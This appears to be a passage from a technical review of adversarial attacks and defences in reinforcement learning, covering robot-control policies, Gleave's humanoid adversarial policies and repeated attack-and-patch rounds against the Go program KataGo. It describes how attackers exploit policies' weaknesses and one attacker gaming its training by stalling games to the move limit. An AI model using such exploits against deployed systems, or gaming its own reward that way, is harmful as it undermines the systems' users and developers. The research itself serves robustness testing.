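ATLA's score on Ant fell from 3,765 under SA-RL, the type of attacker it trained against, to 220 under PA-AD. This drop is weak evidence of overfitting, because the smoothness-only policy never trained against a learned attacker and its score fell by even more. PA-AD is a much stronger attack on Ant. ATLA scored 1,254 points higher than the smoothness-only policy under SA-RL and 1,516 points higher under PA-AD, so the benefit of its training carried over fully.

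HalfCheetah is the better example of an adversary-specific patch. The two attacks were about equally strong against an undefended HalfCheetah policy, which scored −660 under SA-RL and −356 under PA-AD. ATLA scored 2,030 points higher than the smoothness-only policy under SA-RL, the attack it had trained against, but only 64 points higher under PA-AD. The pattern was milder in Walker2d, with gains of 755 under SA-RL and 182 under PA-AD. The comparison is imperfect because the ATLA policies also had a memory, and scores under PA-AD varied widely between episodes.

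On all four robots, PA-ATLA, which was trained against PA-AD, did better than ATLA under PA-AD but slightly worse under SA-RL. On Hopper, the supposedly weaker SA-RL became the more damaging attack by almost 1,000 points, so a tester who ran only the strongest known attack would have overstated PA-ATLA's robustness. Carlini and colleagues had warned about this problem with image classifiers. Even so, PA-ATLA's worst score under the two attacks was higher than ATLA's on every robot. On Ant, it was 2,986, compared with 220 for ATLA.

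### Training without an attacker

One way to keep a defender from overfitting to its training adversary is to train it without one. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) proposed such a method, worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning (WocaR), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*. It estimates, in three stages, how badly the defender could perform under any allowed attack.

First, WocaR bounds the actions the policy might take if an attacker changed its observation in any way the budget allows. This uses a mathematical technique that follows a range of inputs through the network and produces a range of outputs. The range may include actions no attacker could actually cause, but it leaves none out. Next, a second network learns the long-term reward under the worst of those actions, using the recursion

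worst value of action a in state s = immediate reward + γ · (lowest worst value among the actions an attacker could cause in the next state),

where γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Finally, training adjusts the policy to raise both its ordinary value and this worst value, and applies a smoothness penalty that is heavier in states where a wrong action costs more.

If the recursion were solved exactly, it would give a lower bound on the policy's true worst-case performance, whereas testing with an attacker gives only an upper bound. In practice a neural network approximates the solution, so WocaR's estimate isn't a guarantee. The method still assumes a particular threat model, since the range of actions it considers depends on the attacker's budget and on the attacker changing observations.

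Liang and colleagues tested WocaR by training 100 new adversaries for each type of learned attack and reporting the worst result. By each method's lower score under SA-RL and PA-AD, WocaR beat PA-ATLA 2,390 to 1,529 on Hopper, 2,722 to 2,248 on Walker2d, 4,269 to 3,840 on HalfCheetah and 3,164 to 2,986 on Ant. The advantage on Ant is small compared with the variation between episodes. WocaR used three-quarters as many training steps as PA-ATLA on Ant and half as many on the other three robots.

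Liang and colleagues also observed that the Walker2d policy trained by PA-ATLA hopped on one leg, while the WocaR policy lowered its body. They thought the hopping might indicate overfitting to one attacker, but they didn't test this. The same four researchers had developed PA-AD, so they are less likely to have understated its performance. But their average scores for PA-ATLA are identical to those in the earlier paper, so the comparison may not be an independent replication.

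### Regret, and a disputed result with random noise

In *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024) also tried to avoid depending on a training attacker. They define regret as the reward a policy would earn with no adversary minus the reward it earns with one. Minimizing the largest possible regret directly would mean considering every possible adversary, so they use an approximation. At each step, they take the reward the chosen action would earn if the observation were true and subtract the lowest reward that action could earn in any state the agent might actually be in, given that observation. Training minimizes the sum of these differences over time. A driving policy trained this way might leave other cars extra room, in case they are closer than they appear.

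Belaire and colleagues report that PA-ATLA is weak against random changes to its observations, even though these are much easier to resist than a learned attack. Its score fell from 3,449 to 1,564 on Hopper and from 6,289 to 3,414 on HalfCheetah. WocaR and the team's own method, RAD-PPO, lost almost nothing. Belaire and colleagues conclude that defences trained against a specific adversary are robust only to that adversary's behaviour.

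If correct, this result would be an extreme case of an adversary-specific patch, but it conflicts with earlier results. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* reports that PA-ATLA scored 6,215 on HalfCheetah under random noise with the same budget of 0.15, a loss of about 1%, and 4,872 and 3,840 under the two learned attacks. Random noise should not do more damage than attackers trained to find the worst changes, unless those attackers were poor or the policies differed. The Hopper results are harder to compare because Belaire and colleagues used a budget of 0.15 and the earlier paper used 0.075.

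Belaire and colleagues' figures for WocaR also differ from the original. They report a HalfCheetah score of 3,993 with no attack, while Liang and colleagues reported 6,032. Different implementations or training runs could explain both discrepancies. Belaire and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, so their random-noise result is weak evidence until someone else confirms it.

Their tests of their own method vary in strength. On the simulated robots, they used two attacks that don't learn. In earlier work, one of these, which looks for the largest immediate change in the robot's action, reduced an undefended Ant policy's score only to 1,759, while PA-AD reduced it to −2,580. High scores under such attacks are therefore weak evidence about the worst case. On a set of driving tasks, they trained a new attacker against each finished policy and allowed it disturbances about 20% larger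 than the defence was designed to handle. On a highway task, RAD-PPO's score fell only from 21.0 to 20.6, while WocaR's fell from 21.5 to 6.2. This is better evidence for the regret method, though it also comes from the method's inventors.

### When training against an adversary does converge

Training attacker and defender together (co-training) may never stabilize. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) lists this among the known problems with RARL, citing earlier work that found instability even in simple linear systems with quadratic costs. So the instability doesn't come only from large neural networks.

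Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) proved in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* that co-training can reach the most robust policy if the attacker learns much faster than the defender. Their attacker controls another player in the game rather than applying forces to the defender's body or altering what it senses. The attacker may have only partial control, in which case it chooses that player's action with a fixed probability at each step.

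In the simplest version, the attacker finds its best reply to the current defender, and the defender then takes one small step to improve against that reply. Rock, paper, scissors shows why small steps help. In the cycle described earlier, a defender playing paper met scissors and switched completely to rock. With small steps, it shifts only a little probability towards rock each time, and the attacker's best reply changes long before the defender reaches pure rock. The defender then starts shifting towards a different move, and it ends up hovering around an equal mixture of the three.

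Using the notation from the start of the report, let d₁, d₂, …, d_T be the defender after each of T updates. The theorem says that for any tolerance δ > 0 and a large enough T,

average over t of [ min over a of J(d_t, a) ] ≥ max over d of [ min over a of J(d, a) ] − δ.

On average, the defenders produced during training come within δ of the best achievable worst-case score. The number of updates this takes grows as 1/δ² times a polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, the effective length of the game, and a measure of how hard the game is to explore.

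Finding a best reply before every update takes a lot of computation, so Liu and colleagues also proved a version in which both players take gradient steps at different speeds. The attacker's step size is proportional to δ⁴ and the defender's to δ⁸. Ignoring constants, a tolerance of δ = 0.1 makes the attacker's steps 10,000 times larger than the defender's.

The theorem has several conditions:

- Each policy is a table with a separately adjustable probability for every action in every state.
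- The measure of exploration difficulty is bounded. Roughly, play must not spend too much time in states where games rarely begin.
- The attacker learns much faster than the defender, or finds a best reply each time.
- The guarantee covers the average over training. The procedure outputs a defender chosen at random from the whole run, and the theorem as stated doesn't promise that the last one is good.

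These conditions exclude the robot policies in this section. A neural network uses the same weights in every state, so changing them to improve its action in one state can worsen its action in another. The proof doesn't cover this. The table would also be impractically large. Dividing each of Hopper's 11 observed numbers into only ten levels gives 10¹¹ states, and doing the same for Ant's 111 gives 10¹¹¹. Liu and colleagues describe the tabular case as a first step towards more complex policies. They say the theorem extends to the final policy and to gradients estimated from samples, but neither extension removes the need for a table.

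They tested the idea in two games. Kuhn poker is small enough to compute exact best replies, and training with those replies gave the fastest convergence and the least exploitable defenders. Two-speed training came close when the attacker was fast enough. RoboSumo, in which simulated robots wrestle, is too large for exact replies. For this game, they froze the finished defenders and trained new attackers against them. The attackers did worse against the defender from two-speed training than against defenders from single-speed training or two forms of self-play, in which an agent trains against current or earlier versions of itself. A much faster attacker may therefore help in games the theorem doesn't cover.

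## Humanoid players fine-tuned against an adversarial opponent

A robot can also fail against an opponent that never pushes it or tampers with its sensors. Gleave and colleagues showed this in 2019 in two-player games between simulated humanoids, where the attacker controlled only the other player's body. They then trained a defender against the opponent that had beaten it, froze the defender again, and trained a new attacker. This let them compare the same defender's scores against its training adversary and the new one, a comparison missing from the RARL experiments.

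### The games and the attack

A team at OpenAI had built the games and trained the players. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a finish line, and a blocker wins if the runner fails. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout between a kicker and a goalie. In Sumo Humans, a wrestler wins by remaining standing after the other has fallen, and Sumo Ants is the same game with four-legged bodies. Each player observes its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints.

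The players had learned by self-play for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps, against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. This training might make them hard to exploit, since those opponents were also trying to win. Gleave and colleagues froze each player and trained a new opponent, the attacker, against it for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the player's training. Freezing the player let them train the attacker with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the same one that had trained the players. The attacker received a positive reward for winning and a negative reward for losing or drawing. Training one attacker took about eight hours on four processor cores.

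In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over, although the attacker never stood up or touched it. The adversarial goalie in Kick and Defend also lay on the ground and did not try to block the ball.

Lying down loses immediately in sumo, so the attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One of the three wrestlers fell over in 88% of games when it tried to tackle the kneeling figure. Against the other two, the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did. Even these results depended on a rule change by Gleave and colleagues, who gave a loss to a wrestler who fell before being touched, where the original game gave a draw.

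The blocker and the goalie have an advantage as attackers because they win by default if the other player does nothing useful. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Gleave said he suspected that an adversarial kicker would be harder to train, since the kicker would have to make the goalie fall over, then get up and score.

Gleave also said that when the team continued training a normal opponent against the frozen defender instead of starting from scratch, the opponent already won many of its games but didn't improve. Only attackers that started from random weights found the weakness. A tester who gives an existing opponent more training may therefore miss failures that a new attacker would find with little effort.

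### Blindfolding the runner

Gleave and colleagues tested whether an opponent this strange wins just because the defender has never seen anything like it. They tried one opponent that moved at random and another that lay limp. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo, but they won 30% to 50% in Kick and Defend.

They then "masked" the defender by replacing its view of the opponent with fixed values typical of the start of a game, leaving its network unchanged. The table shows how often the runner in You Shall Not Pass lost.

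| Runner | Losses to the normal blocker | Losses to the adversarial blocker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Masked | 78% | 1% |

The masked runner, which couldn't see the adversarial blocker, beat it almost every time. If the blocker had been physically getting in the way, masking the runner should not have helped, and would probably have hurt. The attack therefore worked entirely through what the runner saw, and the attacker had not learned to block. The table also shows that which runner does better depends on the blocker, as in rock, paper, scissors. This is surprising in a game like football, where professionals reliably beat amateurs.

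It is less clear why the runner falls. Gleave and colleagues recorded activity inside the defenders' networks and found that the adversary produced patterns that were very unlikely in normal play. But an opponent moving randomly produced patterns almost as unlikely and hardly ever won, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. Gleave told Filan his best guess was that a defender learns to react to cues in its opponent's posture, and an extreme posture provokes a reaction strong enough to upset its balance. The attack was much less successful in Sumo Ants, where the opponent's joints contribute 15 numbers to the defender's view instead of 24. The attacker may be limited by having fewer numbers to manipulate, but a four-legged body is also harder to topple.

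These policies were strong for their time but small, and in 2020 Gleave expected programs that look several moves ahead to be much harder to attack. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) scaled the method up to KataGo, a leading Go program. Researchers have since extended it to games that are not zero-sum, where an attacker can ruin the result simply by refusing to play. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) rules out this self-sabotage, and its attack still cut one fixed policy's reward from 240 in self-play to 4.6.

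### Training the runner on its adversary

The obvious repair is to train the runner against the blocker that beats it. Gleave and colleagues trained two runners this way, each for 20 million steps. One faced only the adversary. The other faced either the adversary or the normal blocker, chosen at random at the start of each game.

Both repairs worked against the known adversary, whose win rate fell from 87% to around 10%. (The first figure was given as 86% above because the reported win rates for the original pairings vary by a point.) But the runner trained only on the adversary lost its ability to play against the normal blocker, because nothing in its training rewarded keeping that skill. Mixed training mostly prevented this, though the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner may have relied on cues that help against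 a normal opponent but are easy to manipulate, in which case a runner that ignores them will lose some normal performance.

Forgetting remains a problem in more recent work. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that retraining raised a defending team's win rate under attack from 0% to 80% on one game map but lowered its win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%. A developer who tested the team only under attack would have missed this decline and considered the retraining a success.

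Gleave and colleagues then froze the two fine-tuned runners and repeated the attack. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had. In a talk, Gleave and colleagues gave the figures for one fine-tuned runner:

| Runner | Wins for the original adversary | Wins for the new adversary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 86% | 76% |
| Fine-tuned | 11% | 88% |

The fine-tuned runner won 89% of its games against its training adversary and 12% against the new one, so its robustness gap was at least 77 percentage points. Fine-tuning raised its win rate against the training adversary from 14% to 89%, but its lowest known win rate against any attacker barely changed, going from 14% to 12%.

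### What the new tactic says about repeated patching

The new adversaries still lay on the ground, but they won by tripping the runner, whereas the first adversary had never touched it. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, took this as a sign that the fine-tuned runner was "meaningfully more robust", but acknowledged that other failures might remain undiscovered. This view has some support, because the runner no longer fell over just from seeing an odd posture, and an attacker now had to interfere with it physically, as a real blocker would. If each repair removes a whole type of attack and there are only a few types, repeated patching could eventually work.

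The win rates are less encouraging. The new adversary also beat the original runner in 76% of games, so probably the runner could be tripped all along and the first adversary had found an easier way to win. If so, fine-tuning exposed the next weakness without making the runner any harder to beat. One round of fine-tuning can't show how many more weaknesses there are. Gleave and colleagues don't report whether the second adversary took longer to train than the first, which would be useful to know.

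Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATROL*, tested repeated patching by retraining an attacker and a defender against each other's latest version. They did this in simple mathematical games and in more complex ones, including simulated robot games. The process didn't converge, and the resulting defenders were still vulnerable to new adversaries. They also showed analytically that it is not guaranteed to converge even in simple zero-sum games.

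Guo and colleagues' own method, PATROL, trains several policies for each player and searches for an equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can do better by changing its own. To test it, they froze the defenders after training and trained new attackers against them using two methods, the one from Gleave and colleagues and a stronger one that also rewards the attacker for changing the defender's actions. The new attackers generally won less often than attackers trained against self-play defenders, though there was little difference in Sumo Ants. On average, they also did no better than the opponent each PATROL defender had trained with.

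This is good evidence that the method improves on self-play. The proof gives weaker protection than "provable" in the paper's title may suggest. It concerns convergence in the limit, assumes the players' expected rewards vary smoothly with their policies, and doesn't guarantee any particular win rate.

### A population of opponents

Gleave and colleagues had also suggested training the defender against a growing pool of opponents. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested a version with a fixed-size pool. They conjectured that earlier fixes had failed because the defender had trained against too few kinds of adversary.

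Their method alternates between training *n* opponents against a frozen defender and training the defender against all *n* frozen opponents. The opponents share a network design and a goal, and differ only in their random starting weights. Vinitsky and colleagues had also relied on random starting weights to vary their robots' adversaries. Each opponent trains for as many steps as the defender, so the procedure takes *n* + 1 times as many training steps as training the defender alone.

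Czempin and Gleave chose two games much simpler than humanoid wrestling. In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid with obstacles and score by hitting each other with a beam. In Simple Push, two players move around a flat space with two landmarks, one of which is the target. One player knows which and tries to stay near it. The other must work it out by watching, and tries to get close while keeping its opponent away. The attacker controlled the player who knew the target, since that player can mislead the other by how it moves.

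The attack failed in Simple Push until Czempin and Gleave added a channel through which the players could send each other any of 50 symbols. The symbols don't affect the game itself, but they give an attacker more ways to influence what the defender observes. This supports the earlier suggestion from Sumo Ants, without the complication of different bodies.

Czempin and Gleave trained each defender for 25 million steps, then froze it and trained new attackers against it for up to 50 million steps. They used five defenders per setting and three attackers per defender. In Laser Tag, an attack succeeds when the attacker's average score rises above zero, meaning it outscores the defender. The main measure is how many training steps the attacker needs to succeed.

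Against self-play defenders, attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to succeed, less than 60% of the defender's training. In Laser Tag, defenders trained against populations of 20, 40, 60 or 80 opponents. Larger populations generally delayed the first successful attack, though the results were noisy. With 80 opponents, the attacker needed almost twice as many steps, apparently compared with attacking a self-play defender. Robustness also varied less between training runs, which matters to a developer who will deploy only one.

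In Simple Push, Czempin and Gleave mainly compared the attackers' scores after 25 million steps. An attacker facing a self-play defender scored almost twice as much as that defender's normal opponent. Against population-trained defenders, attackers scored only about as much as the normal opponent had scored against the self-play defender. A population of two opponents was enough, and populations of 4, 8 and 16 did not improve the result significantly. Larger populations may add little variety because opponents that differ only in their starting weights end up playing much the same way in so simple a game.

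### Counting the attacker's training steps

The fine-tuned runner shows why the number of steps needed to train a successful attacker is more informative than a win rate against one opponent. The runner's 89% win rate against the old adversary did not predict how it would do against the next. The new adversary's 88% win rate would be the same whether the attack had taken one million steps or a hundred million. Counting steps, as Timbers and colleagues suggested for games like chess, distinguishes between defenders that all lose eventually. It also requires the tester to train a new attacker against each finished defender, so a patch against the old attacker improves the result only if it slows the new one down.

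With 80 opponents, training took 81 × 25 million steps, or about two billion. If the number of steps needed for an attack doubled from just under 15 million, it was still below 30 million, or 1.5% of the steps used for the defence. The defender only has to train once and can train the opponents in parallel, but an 81-fold increase in training is too much for at most a twofold increase in the steps an attack needs.

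The result also depends on how long the attacker trains. Attackers that kept training after their first success eventually beat the population-trained defenders, while those facing self-play defenders got worse after about 20 million steps. Czempin and Gleave conclude that self-play is more robust against attackers that train longer. The averages reasonably support this, but the protection is limited in practice because an attacker can save its best version.

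The count is only an upper bound on the training steps needed to break the defender, because a better attack method might need far fewer. Czempin and Gleave trained the population and the new test attackers with the same algorithm, and they expected the defence to work partly because a new attacker would probably resemble one of the opponents in training. An attacker trained with a different algorithm could need fewer steps.

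## KataGo and nine rounds of attack and defence

Researchers have tested repeated patching more thoroughly on KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, which plays better than the best humans. The humanoid runner was a poor player, and repairing it once could not show how many weaknesses remained. KataGo's developer, David Wu, has trained it on examples of a known attack since December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) attacked the resulting networks, then ran their own nine rounds of attack and defence on an older network. Both defences stopped the attacks used in their training, but newly trained attackers beat both.

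Robustness ought to be easy to achieve in Go. An attacker can only make legal moves, and a program can become harder to exploit without getting worse at the game. Defenders also had one well-understood attack to start with, which even novices can learn to counter.

### How KataGo plays and how it loses

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. A player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it.

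KataGo's neural network takes a board position and outputs promising moves and an estimate of each side's chance of winning. A search then tries those moves and runs the network on the positions they lead to. The size of the search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. KataGo learns by self-play, using the search to play against itself and adjusting the network to predict the search's choices and the winner. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 network needs only 64 visits per move to play above the highest human rating on record.

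*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes two successive attacks on a frozen KataGo. The attacker could not see KataGo's weights, but it could run KataGo's network on any position, and its search used that network instead of its own to model KataGo's replies. The first attacker learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. A new attacker trained against the patched program learned a different strategy, the cyclic attack, which also beat the unpatched program.

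In a cyclic attack, the attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones join into a ring, and the attacker surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group, and usually has many turns to do so. But it rates the ring as safe, and its estimate of its winning chances stays high even after the ring is lost.

This attacker beat an undefended KataGo network from June 2022 in 97% of games at 4,096 visits and 72% at ten million. Training it took about a tenth of the computation used to train KataGo. It loses to human amateurs, so it beats KataGo only by exploiting this weakness. Human experts have learned the attack and used it without a computer's help.

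### Training on positions from the attack

Wu's defence starts a small share of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack is under way. At first the share was 0.08% and the positions were hand-written. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other cyclic positions that KataGo misjudged.

The original attacker soon stopped working. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack's project website, reports that KataGo's May 2023 network, playing without search, beat it in 94.1% of 2,000 games. The researchers then trained the attacker against the new network for another 168 million steps, about a third the length of its original training. It won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. It still used a cyclic attack but had moved the ring from a corner of the board to the middle of one side.

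The December 2023 KataGo network had received 3.3 times as much of this training as the May network. Tseng and colleagues fine-tuned the cyclic attacker again, and it won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also looked for a different kind of attack by taking an early version of the original attacker, saved before it had learned the cyclic attack, and training it against the December 2023 network. After using 6% as much training compute as KataGo had, it won 91% of games at 512 visits with an attack that involved no ring.

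Instead, KataGo "gifts" the attacker two stones by adding a stone that leaves a pair open to capture. The attacker takes the pair. In many similar positions KataGo could then capture one stone back, but here that would repeat an earlier board position, which the superko rule forbids. One of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life, and KataGo loses the game. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network even receives an input marking the moves the rule forbids. The gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule.

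In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, KataGo's developer wrote that the network's predictions in these positions did not change when the superko rule changed. His best guess was that the same shape occurs fairly often in ordinary games, where a different order of moves makes it harmless, and that the network had overgeneralized from those games. The mistake shows up within two or three moves, so a deeper search corrects it fairly easily. The attack's win rate drops sharply above 1,024 visits.

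The gift attacker won no games against the undefended 2022 network, even at four visits. However, Wu found that older networks also misjudged the positions this attacker creates. The attacker had probably specialized in steering one particular network into them. An attacker trained against one defender can therefore fail against another that has the same weakness.

### Another patch and another ring

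In February 2024 Wu added positions from both December attacks to KataGo's training. By May 2024 the gift attacker, which had won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, won none of 200 games, and the cyclic attacker's win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned a cyclic attacker against the May 2024 network. The new attacker built a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of games even when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

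| KataGo network | Attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the defender's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Cyclic, fine-tuned | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, fine-tuned again | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, fine-tuned again | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
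| May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

Tseng and colleagues say that the original attacker's win rate fell to 0% after this defence and that fine-tuning brought it back to 92%, using 8% of the defence's compute. Their introduction gives the 92% without a search level, and the table shows how much the search level matters. The 8% appears to be the ratio of about 1,450 GPU-days of fine-tuning to the roughly 18,400 that KataGo's training used between December 2022 and May 2024. (A GPU-day here is a day's work by one V100 graphics processor.) Nearly all of KataGo's training compute went to ordinary self-play, so the defence itself used much less than 18,400 GPU-days.

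At 4,096 visits, the fine-tuned cyclic attackers won 47%, then 65%, then 75% of games as KataGo received more training against cyclic attacks. These results don't necessarily mean that the networks were getting weaker, because the attackers had trained for different lengths of time and on different schedules. The later patches also did not obviously increase the compute needed for new attacks. Fine-tuning took 1,098 GPU-days for the attack on the December 2023 network and 293 for the attack on the May 2024 network. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the December attacker was slow because it had a long training schedule and happened to settle on a shape that was hard to improve.

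The larger-ring attacker also won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the attacker trained against that network. The weakness therefore existed before the February patch, much as the second humanoid adversary could already trip the original runner.

### Nine rounds

A defence that easily beats each known attacker might become robust by training on enough of them. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a defender and an attacker in turn. Call the defender after round *n* dₙ and the attacker aₙ. They began with the undefended June 2022 network as d₀ and the original cyclic attacker as a₀. Each round had two steps:

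1. Train the previous defender further, playing 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Stop when its win rate against the attacker levels off. The result is dₙ.
2. Freeze dₙ and train the attacker further against it, starting with little search for the defender and increasing the number of visits as the attacker improves. Stop when it wins most games at a chosen search level, or when the budget for the round runs out. The result is aₙ.

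The 18% share was a compromise. The defender learns from both sides' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against an attacker, so 18% of the games supplied about 10% of the training data. In trial runs, raising that share of the data to 20% or more often made KataGo much weaker at ordinary Go, while cutting it to 5% or less slowed the defence's progress. Even at the chosen share, the defence made KataGo somewhat weaker. With 4,096 visits each, the undefended network beat d₉ in 66% of games, although d₉ was still clearly superhuman.

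Over nine rounds, training the attacker took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times as many as the 282 it took to train the defender.

### Reading the cross-play table

Tseng and colleagues played every defender against every attacker, as Vinitsky and colleagues had done with robots. The robots' adversaries came from separate training runs, but the Go players were trained one after another, so a cell's position in the grid of results also shows which player is newer. The first three rounds illustrate the layout.

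| Defender | a₀ | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| d₁ | Training adversary | Trained to beat d₁ | Newer attacker | Newer attacker |
| d₂ | Older attacker | Training adversary | Trained to beat d₂ | Newer attacker |
| d₃ | Older attacker | Older attacker | Training adversary | Trained to beat d₃ |

The lower left of the full table shows defenders playing attackers that already existed when the defenders trained. The defenders usually won these games with at least 16 visits, but stayed vulnerable throughout at four visits. At 256 visits, each new defender quickly learned to beat its training adversary more than 95% of the time, though it rarely reached 100%. In the upper right, where attackers play the defenders they trained on or older ones, the attackers did much better and often won.

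In rock, paper, scissors, repeated patching took the defender back to where it started, but with KataGo, later defenders still beat older attackers. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to the defender's training data, which kept the games from all earlier rounds. Later attackers also beat older defenders, even though their training data no longer included games from earlier rounds. Both sides improved, but a developer who saw only the lower left of the table would conclude that the defence had succeeded.

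But the ninth attacker, a₉, which no defender had trained against, beat d₉ in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

### Attackers from outside the nine rounds

Because a₉ descended from the nine attackers used in the defence steps, a₀ to a₈, its success might have come from long training against the earlier defenders. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two new attackers, called validation adversaries, that played against d₉ but never against d₁ to d₈. One started from the early, non-cyclic version of the original attacker that had also produced the gift attack, and the other from the finished cyclic attacker.

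| Attacker | Share of d₉'s training compute | Win rate at 512 visits | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate at 65,536 visits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a₉ | 26% | Not given | 59% | 42% |
| "Atari" attacker, from the early version | 5% | 81% | 4% | Not given |
| "Stalling" attacker, from the finished version | 9% | 91% | 5% | Not given |

At the end of its training, d₉ with 300 visits beat a₈ in about 97% of games. Even with 512 visits, it won only 9% of games against the stalling attacker. If the extra search did not hurt d₉'s play against a₈, its robustness gap at 512 visits was at least 88 percentage points.

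The atari attacker discovered an unusual form of cyclic attack on its own. *Iterated adversarial training*, from the project website, follows one of its games. Early on, the attacker gets d₉ to build several bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a gap between them, and it is normally strong because if the opponent plays in one half of the gap, the owner can connect through the other. The joints become part of a large ring, which the attacker spends more than 100 moves enclosing. The attacker leaves many of its own stones in atari, where d₉ could capture them on the next move. Then it threatens to split the joints. When d₉ connects them, d₉ fills empty points that the ring needed to survive, and the attacker captures the whole ring on move 223. d₉ could have saved the ring by capturing one of the stones in atari.

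The stalling attacker passes for its first few moves, then builds a more conventional ring. Its win rate depends partly on a KataGo setting that stops d₉ from passing in reply and winning immediately. Changing the setting defeats this attacker, but Tseng and colleagues expect that training with the other setting would have produced another cyclic attack.

The attackers searched 600 positions per move to the defender's 512, but the extra search doesn't explain their success. About half of an attacker's visits run its own network, which is much smaller than KataGo's, so its search takes roughly as much computation as 300 of the defender's visits. When Tseng and colleagues limited the atari, stalling and gift attackers to 64 visits, the attackers still won between 55% and 91% of games against defenders using 512. With no search, they won between 13% and 29%.

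The 5% and 9% shares understate how much compute these attacks needed relative to the defence. The 28,296 GPU-days attributed to d₉ include 21,681 for the original KataGo network, before anyone had tried to defend it. The remaining 6,615 cover the nine defence steps and all the attackers they used. The atari attacker used 1,401 GPU-days, about 21% of those 6,615, so it still needed much less compute than the defence.

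### Attackers that got stuck

Three intermediate defenders, d₅, d₆ and d₈, seemed to resist attack, unlike d₉. The attackers trained against them, a₅, a₆ and a₈, rarely won once the defenders had 16 or more visits. A team that chose its final model by testing each candidate against a newly trained attacker would probably have picked one of these three.

But a₉ beat all three intermediate defenders, even when they used 4,096 visits, though it had trained against none of them. The tests designed to find such an attack had therefore missed it. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three defenders were probably no more robust than d₉, and that the attackers trained against them had got stuck improving the first approach that worked slightly. Two of those attackers had also trained for only a little over 300 GPU-days each, compared with 1,005 for a₉. Attacks on the intermediate defenders may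 still have been harder to find, since a₉'s win rate rose faster in training than those of the three stuck attackers.

Stuck attackers also weaken the defence, because the next defender trains against them. Tseng and colleagues say it isn't clear whether training against such weak attackers teaches the defender anything useful.

The researchers found it hard to tell when an attacker was stuck. The original cyclic attacker had made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The atari attacker improved steadily and then stalled, and the researchers could not tell from its training curve whether it would make a similar jump. As with the humanoids, a strong ordinary player was a poor starting point for an attack: an attacker that started from KataGo's own network made no progress in 50 million steps.

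Attackers can also learn to exploit the rules of their own training. Partway through its run, the gift attacker began prolonging games to the move limit, where the program scored the unfinished board. Tseng and colleagues worried that it would learn to stall in positions that looked won but weren't. They started counting games that reached the limit as losses, which cut the share of such games from 59% to 22%, and then raised the penalty until there were none.

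### Three definitions of robustness

Image attacks have a natural limit, the size of the change to each pixel. Go has no such limit because any sequence of legal moves is allowed, and no program plays perfectly. Tseng and colleagues therefore proposed three definitions of robustness that measure different things.

The first is human robustness. A program is human-robust if an observer who knows everything about the game could find no moments at which a person of ordinary skill, taking over from the program without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately get a substantially better result. The observer chooses the moments because the person would otherwise have to predict the program's mistakes or play better than it throughout. None of the defended programs meet this standard, because in a cyclic attack an amateur who took over in time could capture the small group inside the ring virtually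 every time.

The second, training-compute robustness, is the cost of building a successful attacker. For a defender d and a share of games p,

C(d, p) = the least compute that trains an attacker to beat d in at least 1 − p of games,

where the attacker may use no more computation per move than d does. Dividing by the compute used to train d gives a relative measure. At p = 0.5, the relative measure can't be higher than 1, because repeating d's own training would produce an equally good opponent, which would win half the games. If the attacker had d's weights, it could simply copy them and the cost would be zero, so the measure is only informative when the weights are secret.

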